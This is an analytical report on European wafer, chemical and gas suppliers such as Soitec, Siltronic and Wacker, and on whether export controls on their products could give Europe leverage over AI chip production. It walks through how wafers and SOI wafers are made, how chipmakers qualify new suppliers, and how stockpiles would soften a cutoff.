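# European suppliers of wafers, materials and gases to chipmakers, and whether they give Europe leverage over AI chips

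## What European suppliers sell to chipmakers and how to judge whether they can be replaced

Chip factories (fabs) buy their wafers, chemicals and gases from specialist companies, and several of the most important are European. Soitec and Siltronic make wafers, the thin discs of crystal on which fabs build chips. Merck KGaA sells process chemicals, while Air Liquide and Linde sell gases. All five supply the production of AI hardware, because fabs also make the processors that train and run AI models. Europe already has one recognised source of leverage over that production. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade body of US chipmakers, told the US Commerce Department that American companies rely fully on the EU for critical lithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns. It is less clear whether the materials suppliers give European governments similar leverage,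 and the answer may differ by product.

### From sand to an AI server

The silicon in AI accelerators, processors such as Nvidia's GPUs that are built to train or run AI models, comes from sand. Refiners turn the silica in sand into silicon that is about 98 per cent pure. They then convert this silicon into a gas, distil it and deposit it as solid polysilicon that is at least 99.999999999 per cent pure. Wafer makers melt the polysilicon and grow a single crystal from it. For wafers 300 mm across, the size that advanced chips need, the crystal can be seven feet long and weigh 600 pounds. The wafer makers slice the crystal, grind and polish the slices, and for some customers grow another thin layer of crystal on top to make an epitaxial wafer.

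The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) set out this sequence in separate comments on polysilicon imports. It added that a wafer maker needs the finished chip's specification before it can start growing the crystal, because crystal growth fixes the wafer's electrical resistance and its traces of oxygen, nitrogen and carbon. Wafers are therefore less interchangeable than they look, which matters when judging whether a supplier can be replaced.

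Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* lists polished wafers for memory chips and epitaxial wafers for microprocessors among the company's products, and names Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as its three largest customers. SEMI (2026), the association of chip equipment and materials companies, linked the 2025 growth in wafer shipments to AI demand for both types, with epitaxial wafers going into logic chips and polished wafers into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an accelerator.

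In a fab, each wafer goes through the same few operations repeatedly. One machine lays down a thin film, often from a precursor, a chemical that arrives as a vapour and reacts on the wafer to form a solid layer. Another coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, and prints a pattern in it. Etching then removes the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed, cleaning removes the residue, and polishing flattens the surface for the next layer. The Semiconductor Industry Association counts between 1,000 and 1,500 steps from silicon to finished chip. Tyrwhitt Jones (2023), in *The Impact of a Potential PFAS Restriction on the Semiconductor Sector*, reports that leading devices need more than 2,000 steps and take about 26 weeks to make and test.

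Merck KGaA sells chemicals for depositing and patterning films. Air Liquide sells deposition and etching materials in canisters, but it supplies larger volumes of ultra-pure gases such as nitrogen, hydrogen and argon, which keep the process clean and stable. According to the company's web page *Electronics*, these gases arrive in bulk, by pipeline or from a dedicated plant at the customer's site, and Air Liquide's specialty materials are used in 20 to 250 steps. Linde supplies fabs with the same kinds of gas.

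After the last layer is finished, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into chips and mounts the accelerator in one package with its HBM. Accelerators then go into servers, next to many simpler chips that manage power and move data in and out. Large AI models run on many servers, which exchange data partly through optical transceivers, devices that turn electrical signals into light and back.

Soitec contributes to AI data centres mainly through photonics-SOI wafers, which are used to make chips that guide light. They are a type of silicon-on-insulator (SOI) wafer, which has a thin layer of crystalline silicon on top of a buried layer of glass. Soitec (2026) reported photonics-SOI revenue above $100 million in the year to March 2026, out of total revenue of €592 million. The company was also shipping more wafers for customers to test for co-packaged optics, a design that puts the optical parts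 in the same package as the chip they serve. Because the optical chips are made separately from the accelerators, a shortage of photonics-SOI wafers would leave data centres short of fast links between accelerators but would not stop anyone from making the accelerators.

### Essential, hard to replace, and useful to a government

It is easy to slide from "chipmakers cannot do without this" to "Europe could use this". There are two large steps in between.

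Many inputs are essential to chipmaking, so knowing that one is essential tells us little about whether its supplier has power over chipmakers. Nitrogen, for example, is essential to a fab, but it makes up most of the air. The American Chemistry Council and SOCMA's *Comments of the American Chemistry Council and the Society of Chemical Manufactures* (2025) count more than a thousand chemicals in chipmaking, and note that chip-grade versions often need a purity that few companies can reach.

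How hard it is to replace a supplier has to be judged company by company, and it also depends on the customer. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that for many materials with no ready American substitute, securing new sources would take years, and in some cases decades. That warning concerns American dependence on Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and China as a group, so it does not establish that any one company there is hard to replace. The association was also arguing against broad tariffs, which gave it a reason to stress dependence. Siltronic describes itself as the only wafer manufacturer with headquarters in the Western Hemisphere, which matters to a customer that wants a source outside Asia. But a chipmaker that simply needs wafers can go to the four other companies the association names among the main wafer makers (Shin-Etsu Handotai, Sumco, GlobalWafers and SK Siltron).

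Leverage is a government's ability to change someone else's conduct by threatening to withhold a supply. Even an irreplaceable firm gives its home government no leverage if the government cannot stop it from selling.

Four tests help tell these cases apart. The first is whether the chipmaker has other qualified makers, meaning companies whose product it has already tested and approved for the same use. This matters more than the number of firms that make something similar, because only an approved rival can ship straight away. Approved rivals also need spare capacity, because they help very little if they are all sold out.

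If no approved rival has spare capacity, the length of a shortage depends on how long it takes to switch suppliers. That includes the months or years the chipmaker spends approving a new supplier and, if necessary, the time that supplier needs to build a plant. If customers can replace a sole supplier in six weeks, a government can use that supplier to put pressure on them for six weeks at most.

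Stocks can then cover some or all of that gap, and they last longer when only part of the supply stops. If a fab holds three months' worth of a chemical and loses a supplier that provided 30 per cent of it, the stock lasts ten months as long as the other approved suppliers keep delivering. In general, a stock worth *S* months of use lasts *S*/*f* months when a fraction *f* of the supply disappears, provided the stock suits the same process steps. Production suffers only if switching takes longer than that. With wafers, the fab has an additional buffer because those already inside it go on being made into chips for months after deliveries end. It has much less of a buffer for a gas that flows in continuously from the plant next door.

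The last test is whether a government can stop the supply. That depends on where the plant is, who owns it and what the law permits, rather than on the technical facts above.

A made-up case shows why the place of production deserves its own test. Imagine a French company that is the only approved maker of a precursor for one layer of an AI accelerator. Approving a second maker would take two years, and the fabs hold three months of stock. On the first three tests the company looks like a chokepoint, because the fabs could not replace it before their stock ran out. But it makes the precursor in Taiwan, from local ingredients, near the fabs that buy it, so a French export ban would stop no shipments. France would have to control what the company's Taiwanese subsidiary does, and Taiwan's government would have strong reasons to keep the plant running. The case is plausible, since Air Liquide's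 *Semiconductors* (2026) announced the company's first large-scale advanced materials plant in Taiwan, in Taichung, and mentioned that customers ask for security of supply.

### How a chipmaker approves a new supplier

Qualification, the testing by which a chipmaker approves a supplier's product for production, accounts for most of the time it takes to switch suppliers. Nair and Chin (2019) note in *General Process Change Qualification framework for Wafer Fabrication* that industry standards and the company's own specifications require it for any process change, and that outsiders know little about how companies carry it out. The details vary, but the sequence is roughly as follows.

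The supplier first sends samples, and the chipmaker checks their composition against its specification. BioPharm International's *Applying Lessons Learned from the Semiconductor Industry* (2019), an article by two managers at the chemicals supplier Avantor, describes chipmakers tracking impurities down to parts per trillion and expecting every later delivery to match. If the samples pass, the fab runs the material on test wafers, which it will never sell, and measures results such as film thickness or the number of defects. It then runs pilot lots, small batches of real product that go through the whole process, so that engineers can compare the share of working chips with what the old material gives. A single full round takes 26 weeks for a leading device. The chipmaker approves the material for volume production only after this, and its own customers may want a say as well. The Semiconductor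 Industry Association points out that both the manufacturer and the end customer must qualify a wafer. A failure at any stage can send the material back to an earlier one.

Siltronic's new wafer plant in Singapore shows how long approval can take. According to Siltronic's *Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), chief executive Michael Heckmeier told analysts in March 2025 that the plant had produced its first test wafers in November 2023 and had won several approvals for less demanding wafers during 2024. He expected approvals for prime wafers, the ones that mattered commercially, to take several quarters and arrive around the middle of 2025, about 20 months after the first test wafers. Siltronic (2024) had already reported delays. The annual report confirms that the plant qualified for products of numerous customers in 2025.

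A newcomer would probably need more than 20 months, because Siltronic was already a long-standing supplier to the customers testing its wafers. But demand for wafers was weak and nobody was in a hurry, so testing could take less time when chipmakers need wafers urgently.

Chemicals seem to take longer, though the published figures are for switching to a different substance rather than a different supplier. Tyrwhitt Jones collected estimates from chip companies, which had commissioned the work, of how long they would need to replace PFAS, a family of fluorine compounds that regulators may restrict. The companies estimated three to four years where a suitable substitute already exists and the equipment can stay as it is, three to more than ten years where machines or processes must change, and five to more than 25 years, with no guarantee of success, where someone must first invent the substitute.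 These estimates may be high because the companies were arguing against a ban. A chipmaker that buys the same molecule from a second maker should finish sooner, because it skips the search for a substitute and most of the redesign. It still has to test for differences in impurities, and companies seldom publish how long that takes.

Chipmakers qualify new materials carefully, and avoid switching where possible, because small losses multiply over a thousand steps. If each of 1,000 steps worked 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 37 per cent of the output would survive. Keeping 90 per cent requires each step to work about 99.99 per cent of the time. Once engineers reach that level, they write down every detail as the "process of record" and stop changing it. A cheaper chemical might save a little money on one step, but a bad one can spoil wafers for weeks before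 anyone traces the cause. SEMI's *Material Qualification for Yield Improvement and Cost Saving in Advanced FEOL*, a conference abstract, puts the damage from poor qualification at up to millions of dollars in lost production wafers.

Chipmakers are this cautious when they have a choice. If the old material has run out and the alternative to a risky new one is an idle fab, a somewhat lower yield may become acceptable. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Materials Are in High Demand* quotes an executive whose customer had to qualify a new photoresist because the original was no longer available. Published qualification times are therefore best read as describing normal conditions. In an emergency, chipmakers would try to go faster, but it is hard to know in advance how much faster they could go.

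### What kinds of evidence can settle the question

Manufacturing details can show why a rival would struggle to copy a product, but not whether one has already done so and won approval. Market shares, prices and contracts are better evidence of that. Customers who pay deposits to reserve future output are probably worried about shortages. Even so, a company with a small share of the whole market may be the only approved source for one step in one fab, which market-wide figures don't show.

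Past accidents, such as fires and earthquakes, give the most direct evidence of how long chipmakers take to switch suppliers and how well their stocks hold up under pressure. They are a weaker guide to deliberate cutoffs, because after an accident everyone involved wants the supply restored. Cases in which a state cut a supply on purpose show how the target responds when it has to plan for a stoppage with no end date, for example by stockpiling or paying for new producers. However, there are few such cases, and they involve other products.

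The law determines which government could give an order and which plants it would cover, but not whether a government would accept the consequences of giving it. Estimates of lost AI hardware have to combine all of these factors, and they depend heavily on how much stock companies hold and how fast they could switch suppliers, which companies mostly don't disclose.

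## How ordinary silicon wafers are made: Siltronic and Wacker

Siltronic buys most of its polysilicon, the purified silicon that it melts to grow crystals, from Wacker Chemie, a German chemicals group. The two companies share a site at Burghausen in Bavaria, where Siltronic also buys services from Wacker. Wacker owned 30.83 per cent of Siltronic at the end of 2025 and has been selling shares since. A European government that wanted to hold back wafers could therefore restrict either the polysilicon or the finished wafers, and one may be harder to replace than the other.

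### Purifying the silicon

Producers react crude silicon with hydrogen chloride to make trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at about 32°C. They distil it repeatedly, then pass its vapour, mixed with hydrogen, over thin, electrically heated silicon rods. Silicon from the vapour builds up on the rods over several days. Ceccaroli, Ovrelid and Pizzini put the energy needed for chip-grade silicon at hundreds of kilowatt-hours per kilogram, which is one reason electricity prices matter so much to producers.

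Workers then break the rods into chunks, which can leave traces of metal on the surface. Wacker's plant removes the outermost layer of the chunks with acid, then rinses and packs them in a cleanroom (Wacker, 2025). A new line for these steps cost the company more than €300 million.

The industry measures silicon purity in "nines". Wacker advertises twelve, or 99.9999999999 per cent. Bernreuter Research's *A silicon purity of 12N only exists in the world of marketers* (2025) disputes this, using measurements of Wacker's own material. The count covers only dopants, elements such as boron and phosphorus that change how silicon conducts, and leaves out carbon, oxygen and metals. In the best samples, dopants added up to nine atoms per trillion, or eleven nines.

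The difference between eleven and twelve nines of purity probably matters little for most wafers. It amounts to nine atoms per trillion, or about 4.5 × 10¹¹ atoms in a cubic centimetre of silicon. A wafer maker typically adds around 10¹⁵ atoms of boron to the same volume, about two thousand times as many. Customers care more that each delivery matches the last, because a batch with a little extra phosphorus or iron can spoil a crystal that took days to grow. Wacker says it has to guarantee the purity of every bag.

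### Growing the crystal

The wafer maker melts the chunks in a quartz crucible at just over 1,414°C, dips a small seed crystal into the melt and slowly draws it upwards while turning it. Atoms from the melt attach to the seed and continue its pattern, so the silicon grows into a cylinder that is a single crystal. Every large maker of 300 mm wafers uses this method, called the Czochralski process.

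The crucible slowly dissolves and releases oxygen. The finished crystal contains roughly ten oxygen atoms per million, about a million times the level of dopants in the polysilicon. Wafer makers leave some of it in because small clusters of oxygen deep inside the wafer trap stray metal atoms that would otherwise reach the surface, where the transistors are. The wafer maker GW Semi demonstrates this by contaminating half a wafer with copper, heating it to 900°C and letting it cool. Without effective traps, the copper gathers at the surface. The crystal grower therefore has to hit the oxygen target that each customer sets.

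Crystal defects are harder to control. If the grower pulls too fast for the rate at which the crystal cools near the melt, too many atoms are missing from the pattern and the gaps merge into voids up to about 100 nanometres wide, larger than a modern transistor. If the grower pulls too slowly, surplus atoms collect and distort the pattern. The band of pulling conditions that avoids both problems is only around 10 per cent wide, and the grower has to stay inside it across the crystal's full width and along most of its length, over a pull that lasts days. Newcomers probably find this step the hardest to copy, since it depends on furnace design and on many years of adjustments that companies keep secret.

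Siltronic also grows crystals up to 200 mm across by the float-zone method, which melts a narrow band of a silicon rod without a crucible. These crystals contain very little oxygen, which some high-voltage power chips require.

### Slicing, polishing and adding a layer

Machines grind the crystal to an exact diameter, and a saw with many parallel wires cuts it into slices. Grinding and etching remove the saw damage. Polishing machines then flatten both faces and give the front a final, gentler polish. The wafer maker cleans each wafer and scans it with a laser for particles. A finished 300 mm wafer is 775 micrometres thick and weighs about 128 grams.

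Many companies can saw silicon, and solar panel makers do it on a much larger scale than chip wafer makers. Polishing and cleaning wafers to the standard of advanced chips is harder, partly because improving one property can worsen another. Longer polishing can smooth the middle of a wafer but wear down its edge, and a stronger cleaning bath removes more particles but can roughen the surface.

Some wafers go through one more step, epitaxy. The wafer maker heats the polished wafer to around 1,100°C in a gas that contains silicon, and a new layer a few micrometres thick grows on top, continuing the crystal underneath. Because this layer grows from gas rather than from the melt, it has no voids from crystal pulling and almost no oxygen. The wafer maker can also give it a different level of dopants from the wafer below, which helps chip designers prevent unwanted currents.

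Chipmakers keep their exact limits confidential. The figures below are typical orders of magnitude for leading-edge 300 mm wafers.

| Property | Typical requirement | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Flatness | Height varies by about 20 nanometres or less across an area of 26 × 8 mm | Part of the printed pattern is out of focus |
| Particles | At most a few dozen per wafer, counting those larger than roughly 20 to 30 nanometres | Broken or bridged lines in the circuit |
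| Crystal defects | Almost no detectable voids near the surface | Leaking or failing transistors |
| Metals on the surface | Under 10¹⁰ atoms of each metal per square centimetre, or about one for every 70,000 silicon atoms | Leakage, and memory cells that lose their charge |
| Oxygen | Around ten atoms per million, within a range the customer sets | Too few traps for metals, or a weaker wafer that warps |

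If a site on the wafer were a kilometre long, bumps would have to be less than a millimetre high to meet the flatness limit. Lithography machines can focus only within a very narrow range of heights, and the layers already on the chip use up part of that range.

### How far one maker's wafers can replace another's

Siltronic makes epitaxial wafers for logic chips, polished wafers for memory, and low-resistance wafers for power chips, which convert and switch the electricity that servers use. Siltronic (2026) reported that servers and data centres were driving strong demand for 300 mm wafers in the first half of 2026, while makers of power chips still held too much stock. The company aims to be among the three largest makers of both leading-edge and power wafers, which suggests that it is not yet in the top three for both.

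Its four main competitors offer the same broad types. Siltronic estimates that the five together meet roughly 75 per cent of world demand. Standards fix the diameter and thickness, so any fab's machines can handle a wafer from any of the five. The wafers differ mainly in their oxygen level, how defects spread through the crystal, the exact shape of the edge and the recipe for the epitaxial layer. A fab tunes its heating steps to these details, and a wafer that meets the written specification may still behave slightly differently.

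Siltronic uses standardised processes and largely identical machinery at its 300 mm plants in Freiberg, Burghausen and Singapore, partly to make customer approval simpler. Even so, customers had to approve wafers from the new Singapore plant separately, and Siltronic has only "in some cases" had the same customer product approved at several sites. So a chipmaker cannot replace a Freiberg wafer with one from Singapore, let alone one from Japan, unless it has already tested the replacement.

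Large chipmakers generally do that testing in advance for several suppliers. They use tens of thousands of wafers a month, so if they had only one source, a problem at one crystal plant could idle a factory worth many billions of dollars. A second supplier also gives them a better bargaining position and helps engineers trace faults. If chips start failing on one maker's wafers but not on another's, the wafers are a likely cause.

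Chipmakers don't publish which wafers they have approved, but Siltronic's list of business risks gives some indirect evidence that its customers can buy elsewhere. Its ten largest customers account for more than two-thirds of sales, and the company warns that major customers could sharply reduce or end their orders. It also warns that it could lose customers altogether over small variations in its deliveries.

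How quickly they could go there depends on spare capacity, which was shrinking in 2026. Siltronic's 300 mm lines were running at a high level, and more customers wanted to secure wafers for the medium and long term. Memory makers were also starting to rebuild wafer stocks as a precaution. If the other four suppliers were as busy, they could immediately replace only part of Siltronic's output. Chipmakers would then have to choose which products to make first, and would probably favour AI chips. Siltronic says memory makers already give AI priority over phones and PCs when capacity is short.

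### How long a new wafer plant takes

If approved rivals had no spare capacity, someone would have to build a new plant. Siltronic decided in July 2021 to build a second 300 mm plant at its Singapore site. It produced the first test wafers 28 months later, and the plant began operating at the start of 2024. By August 2025 the plant had enough of its key approvals for Siltronic to start depreciating most of it. The plant took about four years to go from decision to commercial readiness, and the company expects to raise output gradually over several more years.

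Weak demand slowed the approvals but probably not the construction, since Siltronic decided to build to meet growing demand and key customers' expansion projects, and some customers paid in advance. More than two years therefore looks like a realistic minimum for getting from a decision to test wafers, even for an experienced company building on its own site and copying its own machinery. In an emergency, chipmakers could shorten the approval that follows, but they can do little about the time needed to put up a building and install crystal furnaces.

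It is also unclear whether a wafer maker would choose to build. Siltronic invested about €3.7 billion company-wide between 2021 and 2025, with Singapore as its main project. Depreciation on that investment was the largest reason its gross margin fell from 17 per cent in the first half of 2025 to minus 6.4 per cent a year later. In mid-2026 the company said that wafer prices were improving but still too low to justify much more investment, especially further expansion in Singapore. A sudden shortage would raise prices, but it might be over before a new plant opened in 2030, for example if a government had caused the shortage and then ended it.

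### Wacker's place in the supply of polysilicon

When Wacker opened its new cleaning line in July 2025, chief executive Christian Hartel said "no polysilicon from WACKER, no AI" and that every second computer chip was made from Wacker's polysilicon. Wacker's *Capital Markets Day 2026* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, nearly half of all chips. Both are the company's own estimates, and neither announcement includes the calculation.

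Wacker's rank is better established than its market share. According to pv magazine's *China dominates global polysilicon capacity says Bernreuter Research* (2025), outside analysts also consider Wacker the largest producer of semiconductor-grade polysilicon. Wacker's annual report for 2025 places the American company Hemlock second and Japan's Tokuyama third. The National Foreign Trade Council (2025), a US business association, also places the leading suppliers in the United States, Germany and Japan. Wacker makes polysilicon at Burghausen and Nünchritz in Germany and at Charleston in Tennessee, and the new line for the highest grade is at Burghausen.

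Chip-grade material makes up 2.4 per cent of world polysilicon output, according to US Commerce Department findings that President Trump cited in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives into the United States* (2026). Nearly all the rest goes into solar panels. The department argued that producers rely on solar volumes to keep down the unit cost of every grade, so a collapse in their solar business can endanger their chip business too. The proclamation uses this argument to justify protecting American producers, but Wacker's accounts suggest that it faces the same pressure. Its polysilicon division made an operating loss of €51.2 million on sales of €882.9 million in 2025. The chip-grade business did very well, but low solar prices and volumes and German energy costs reduced the division's earnings.

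So far, Wacker has responded by shifting towards semiconductor customers. It wants to double its 2024 sales to them by 2030. PV Tech's *Wacker's polysilicon earnings slashed due to solar market challenges* (2026) reports that growth in chip-grade material lifted the division's total sales by 3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, although its earnings fell.

Wacker's polysilicon looks harder to replace than Siltronic's wafers, mainly because it makes up a larger share of its market. If Wacker supplies 45 per cent of the world's chip-grade polysilicon, the remaining producers would have to raise their output by 82 per cent to replace it. If a wafer maker with a tenth of its market stopped production, the others would need to raise theirs by only 11 per cent.

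Expanding takes time here as well. Wacker took about two and a half years, from autumn 2022 to May 2025, to build the new cleaning line and put it into operation, even though it already had the reactors, the customers and decades of experience. The line raised capacity for the highest grade by more than 50 per cent. Hemlock and Tokuyama have comparable experience, so they might match that pace, but each would have to expand by more than Wacker did.

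Stockpiles could considerably reduce the impact, because polysilicon is a solid that keeps well in sealed bags and is cheap next to the chips made from it. If a wafer maker needs about 250 grams of polysilicon for each 300 mm wafer, twice the wafer's final weight to allow for sawdust and the unusable ends of the crystal, then supplying a large fab with 100,000 wafers a month takes about 300 tonnes a year. At $21 per kilogram, the US minimum price for imported polysilicon since 4 December 2026, that would cost little more than $6 million. Chip-grade material costs more, but even at three times the price a year's reserve would cost less than $20 million, a small sum for a company that makes AI chips.

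If wafer makers lost half their polysilicon supply, a reserve of fifteen months' normal use would last thirty months, about as long as Wacker needed for its new line. Wafer makers don't disclose how much they hold. Few are likely to hold that much without a particular reason to worry, though they could build up a reserve fairly cheaply if they saw a cut-off coming.

Siltronic, which depends on Wacker more than most, has taken precautions. It has approved polysilicon from several Wacker plants and from other suppliers, but warns that relying on alternatives could cause delays and extra costs. A halt to polysilicon deliveries from Germany would affect Siltronic's plants in both Germany and Singapore, as well as any Asian wafer maker that buys from Wacker, whereas a halt to German wafer exports would not affect the wafers Siltronic makes in Singapore. The Asian wafer makers could turn to Hemlock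 and Tokuyama, but Wacker's other customers would do the same.

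## How silicon-on-insulator wafers are made, and why AI data centres need them: Soitec

Soitec buys finished silicon wafers, some of them from the Japanese company Shin-Etsu Handotai, instead of growing its own crystals. It turns them into silicon-on-insulator (SOI) wafers, in which a buried layer of glass stops electric current, or light, from leaking out of the silicon on top.

The top layer of silicon is hard to make because it has to sit on glass. Siltronic adds silicon to wafers by epitaxy, in which the new atoms line up with the crystal underneath. Glass has no regular pattern for them to line up with, so silicon deposited on it forms many tiny crystals that conduct badly and scatter light. Soitec instead takes a thin layer from a finished crystal and bonds it to a second wafer, with the glass in between.

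### Splitting one wafer to coat another

CEA-Leti, a public research laboratory in Grenoble, developed the method in the early 1990s, and Soitec sells it under the name Smart Cut. Soitec's *Document d'enregistrement universel 2024-2025* (2025), its annual filing with the French markets regulator, includes a diagram of the steps. Soitec keeps its exact settings secret, so the doses and temperatures below are typical values.

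Soitec first heats a wafer, called the donor, in oxygen or steam until its surface turns to glass. It then fires hydrogen ions through the glass into the silicon. The ions have nearly the same energy, so most stop at nearly the same depth, about 0.4 micrometres at 40 kiloelectronvolts. Around 5 × 10¹⁶ ions per square centimetre weaken the crystal along that plane without breaking it.

Machines then clean the donor and press it against a second wafer, the base. If both surfaces are clean and smooth enough, they stick at room temperature without glue, because the water molecules on them attract each other. Soitec heats the pair to around 500°C, which makes the hydrogen collect in flat microscopic cracks. The pressure in the cracks rises, and they spread until they join up. The donor splits along the whole plane, leaving its glass and a thin film of its crystal on the base. Further heating,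 to above 1,000°C, turns the weak attraction between the glass and the base into permanent chemical bonds. The split surface is still too rough for making chips, so Soitec smooths it by annealing and polishing.

The donor wafer loses only a sliver of its thickness, so Soitec can polish it and reuse it up to ten times. Without reuse, each SOI wafer would require two ordinary wafers. Getting eleven layers from each donor reduces that to about 1.1. Reuse takes up factory space, however. Soitec can recycle 600,000 wafers of 300 mm a year at Bernin, its home site near Grenoble.

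An older method bonds two wafers and grinds one almost completely away. This wastes a wafer each time, and the grinding can leave the remaining layer uneven by half a micrometre, which is more than the full thickness of the layer most optical chips need. Soitec says manufacturers now use Smart Cut for nearly all SOI wafers sold worldwide.

### What spoils a wafer

Silicon is stiff, so a speck of dust one micrometre high keeps two wafers apart for several millimetres around it, and the film does not transfer there. The film also stops a millimetre or two short of the rim, because the wafers' rounded edges do not touch.

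The film's thickness is harder to control than dust. The hydrogen ions pass through the glass first, so uneven glass shifts the depth at which they stop. Polishing removes bumps but can make the thickness less even, because it wears down some parts of the film faster than others. *Substrate engineering for the benefit of advanced devices and integration* (Bonnin, 2025), a trade fair presentation on Soitec's behalf, described how the company corrects this by adjusting an etching step to each wafer. The standard deviation of the thickness is down to 0.32 per cent of the target. On its thinnest SOI product, Soitec keeps the top layer within half a nanometre of the target at every measured point across millions of wafers. Half a nanometre is about the width of one repeating unit of the silicon crystal.

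A rival would have to match this in volume production, which is probably harder than carrying out the basic steps. Researchers have published a great deal about hydrogen splitting but much less about keeping the result the same across a million wafers.

### Phone radios, low-power processors and light

Soitec sells several kinds of SOI wafer. Customers cannot substitute one for another, because the thickness of the two layers determines what the wafer can be used for. The table gives typical figures for the three most important kinds.

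| Wafer | Top silicon | Buried glass | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-SOI | 50 to 150 nanometres | 200 to 400 nanometres | Chips that switch and amplify radio signals in phones |
| FD-SOI | About 12 nanometres | 20 to 25 nanometres | Low-power processors for phones, cars and small devices |
| Photonics-SOI | 220 to 300 nanometres | 2,000 to 3,000 nanometres | Chips that guide light |

RF-SOI wafers have a base that conducts electricity very poorly, which keeps radio signals from draining into it. Soitec says that almost every smartphone contains chips built on these wafers. In FD-SOI, the silicon film is thin enough for a transistor's gate to control all of it, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. The glass is also thin enough that designers can apply a voltage to the base wafer to make the transistors faster or use less power.

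Mainstream AI accelerators don't use these wafers. TSMC makes the AI processors that Nvidia, AMD and Google design, and it builds their transistors directly on ordinary silicon. Memory makers do the same with HBM. AMD and IBM sold large processors built on SOI for years, but in the 2010s most of the industry moved to transistors shaped like thin upright fins, which cut leakage in a similar way and work on cheaper wafers.

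Soitec's link to AI data centres is optical, through its photonics-SOI wafers. The company reports these in a division named "Edge & Cloud AI", which also sells FD-SOI for small devices, so the name can obscure that link. Photonics-SOI brought in less than half of the division's revenue in the year to March 2026.

### What an optical link does

Copper wires can connect accelerators inside a cabinet, but they lose too much of the signal over longer distances. For those links, data centres use glass fibre with an optical transceiver at each end.

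In a network with two tiers of switches and no bottlenecks, each accelerator needs one link to the lower tier and, on average, one more between the tiers. Each optical link needs a transceiver at both ends, so the network needs four transceivers per accelerator if all the links are optical, or two if the links to the lower tier are copper.

Inside a silicon-photonics transceiver, a laser supplies a steady beam, and a chip built on a photonics-SOI wafer splits it into several lanes and writes data onto each. One common way to write the data is to divide the beam between two paths and apply a voltage to the silicon in one of them. The voltage changes the number of charge carriers there, which changes the speed of the light. When the two halves meet again, they reinforce or cancel each other depending on the voltage, so the beam brightens and dims with the data. At the receiving end, a detector,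 often a patch of germanium grown on the silicon, turns the light back into electrical current.

Silicon emits hardly any light, so manufacturers make the laser from another material, usually indium phosphide, and attach it to the silicon chip or place it alongside. This dependence on a second scarce material matters to anyone trying to do without photonics-SOI.

Hsu (2026), in *SiPh shifts optical module bottleneck upstream*, an analysis for the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES, reported that most optical modules running at 800 gigabits per second or faster were already switching to silicon photonics. Most of these are pluggable, so a technician can pull one out of its socket and insert another. Soitec (2026) attributed its growth in the spring of 2026 mainly to pluggable modules and to designs that place the optics near the package, while co-packaged designs, which have no such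 socket, were still going through industrial qualification.

### Why the glass must be thick and the silicon even

To make an optical chip, the chipmaker etches the top silicon layer into strips less than half a micrometre wide to carry light, then covers them with more glass. Light travels through silicon at about 40% of its speed in glass, so light inside a strip reflects back completely if it hits the wall at more than about 24 degrees from the perpendicular. The large difference in speed also lets a strip bend within a few micrometres without losing much light, so hundreds of optical parts fit on one chip.

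Reflection is only part of the story, because the strip is narrower than the wavelength of the light. Some of the light runs along in the glass just outside the strip, and its intensity *I* falls with the distance *d* from the surface:

*I*(*d*) = *I*(0) × e^(−*d*/*L*), where *L* = λ / (4π√(*n*² − *n*_glass²))

λ is the wavelength in air, *n* is the effective refractive index of the strip (a measure of how much it slows the light) and *n*_glass is that of glass. With λ = 1,550 nanometres, *n* = 2.4 and *n*_glass = 1.44, which are typical values, *L* comes to about 64 nanometres.

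The base wafer below the glass is also silicon, so any light that reaches it escapes. If the glass were 145 nanometres thick, as it was in some SOI processors, about a tenth of the intensity at the strip's surface would remain at the base wafer, and the light would drain away almost at once. With 2,000 nanometres of glass, less than a trillionth would remain. The extra thickness is useful because light of the other polarisation spreads further into the glass, as does light passing from the strip into a fibre.

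The thick glass makes the wafer harder to produce. Steam has to diffuse through the glass that has already formed, so the growing time rises roughly with the square of the thickness. At 1,100°C, two micrometres take about eight hours and three take about eighteen. Silicon also shrinks more than glass as it cools, so a two-micrometre film on one side only would bow a 300 mm wafer by more than a third of a millimetre, unless the wafer maker leaves a similar film on the back.

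The top layer needs to be even because its thickness sets how fast light travels through the strip. Some modulators use a tiny ring of silicon that responds only to wavelengths that fit around it a whole number of times. If the silicon is one nanometre thicker than planned, those wavelengths shift by roughly one to two nanometres, and the neighbouring data channel may be only about a nanometre away. Designers can retune the ring with small heaters, but these use power, and data centres buy the devices partly to save power.

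Bonnin connects the thickness of the top layer to modulator speed, light loss in the circuits and the number of chips that pass their tests. A rough surface scatters light in the strips and makes the detectors less sensitive. He also lists a low density of bulk micro-defects in the base wafer. These defects are the same kind of oxygen clusters that makers of ordinary wafers leave in on purpose to trap metals. So a wafer that suits a logic fab may not suit Soitec, and a shortage of the right base wafers could hold back photonics-SOI too.

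### Who else could make photonics-SOI

The bank UBS estimates Soitec's share of the market at 95 per cent, according to the Reuters report *Soitec locks customers into multi-year deals as AI wafer demand surges* (Vifflin, 2026). Soitec's annual filing names Shin-Etsu Handotai and the Taiwanese company GlobalWafers as competitors in the product group that includes photonics-SOI. Neither competitor publishes how many photonics wafers it makes.

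Shin-Etsu Handotai looks best placed to step in. It grows its own crystals, whereas Soitec buys its wafers, and it competes with Soitec in SOI for phones and cars, so it already has the furnaces, implanters and bonding machines. It has held a Smart Cut licence since 1997 and renewed it in March 2023 for ten years. The licence requires no working contact between the companies beyond Shin-Etsu Handotai reporting its sales so that Soitec can calculate royalties. Shin-Etsu Handotai doesn't depend on Soitec for technical help, so Soitec could not slow its expansion by withholding it. Soitec in turn depends partly on Shin-Etsu Handotai, which is a strategic supplier of its raw wafers and also a minority shareholder.

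GlobalWafers also had a licence, but Soitec terminated it on 31 October 2023 and says GlobalWafers owes it money. GlobalWafers was contesting the termination in court when Soitec published its filing in June 2025. Soitec had offered a new licence if GlobalWafers paid its debts and accepted fair terms.

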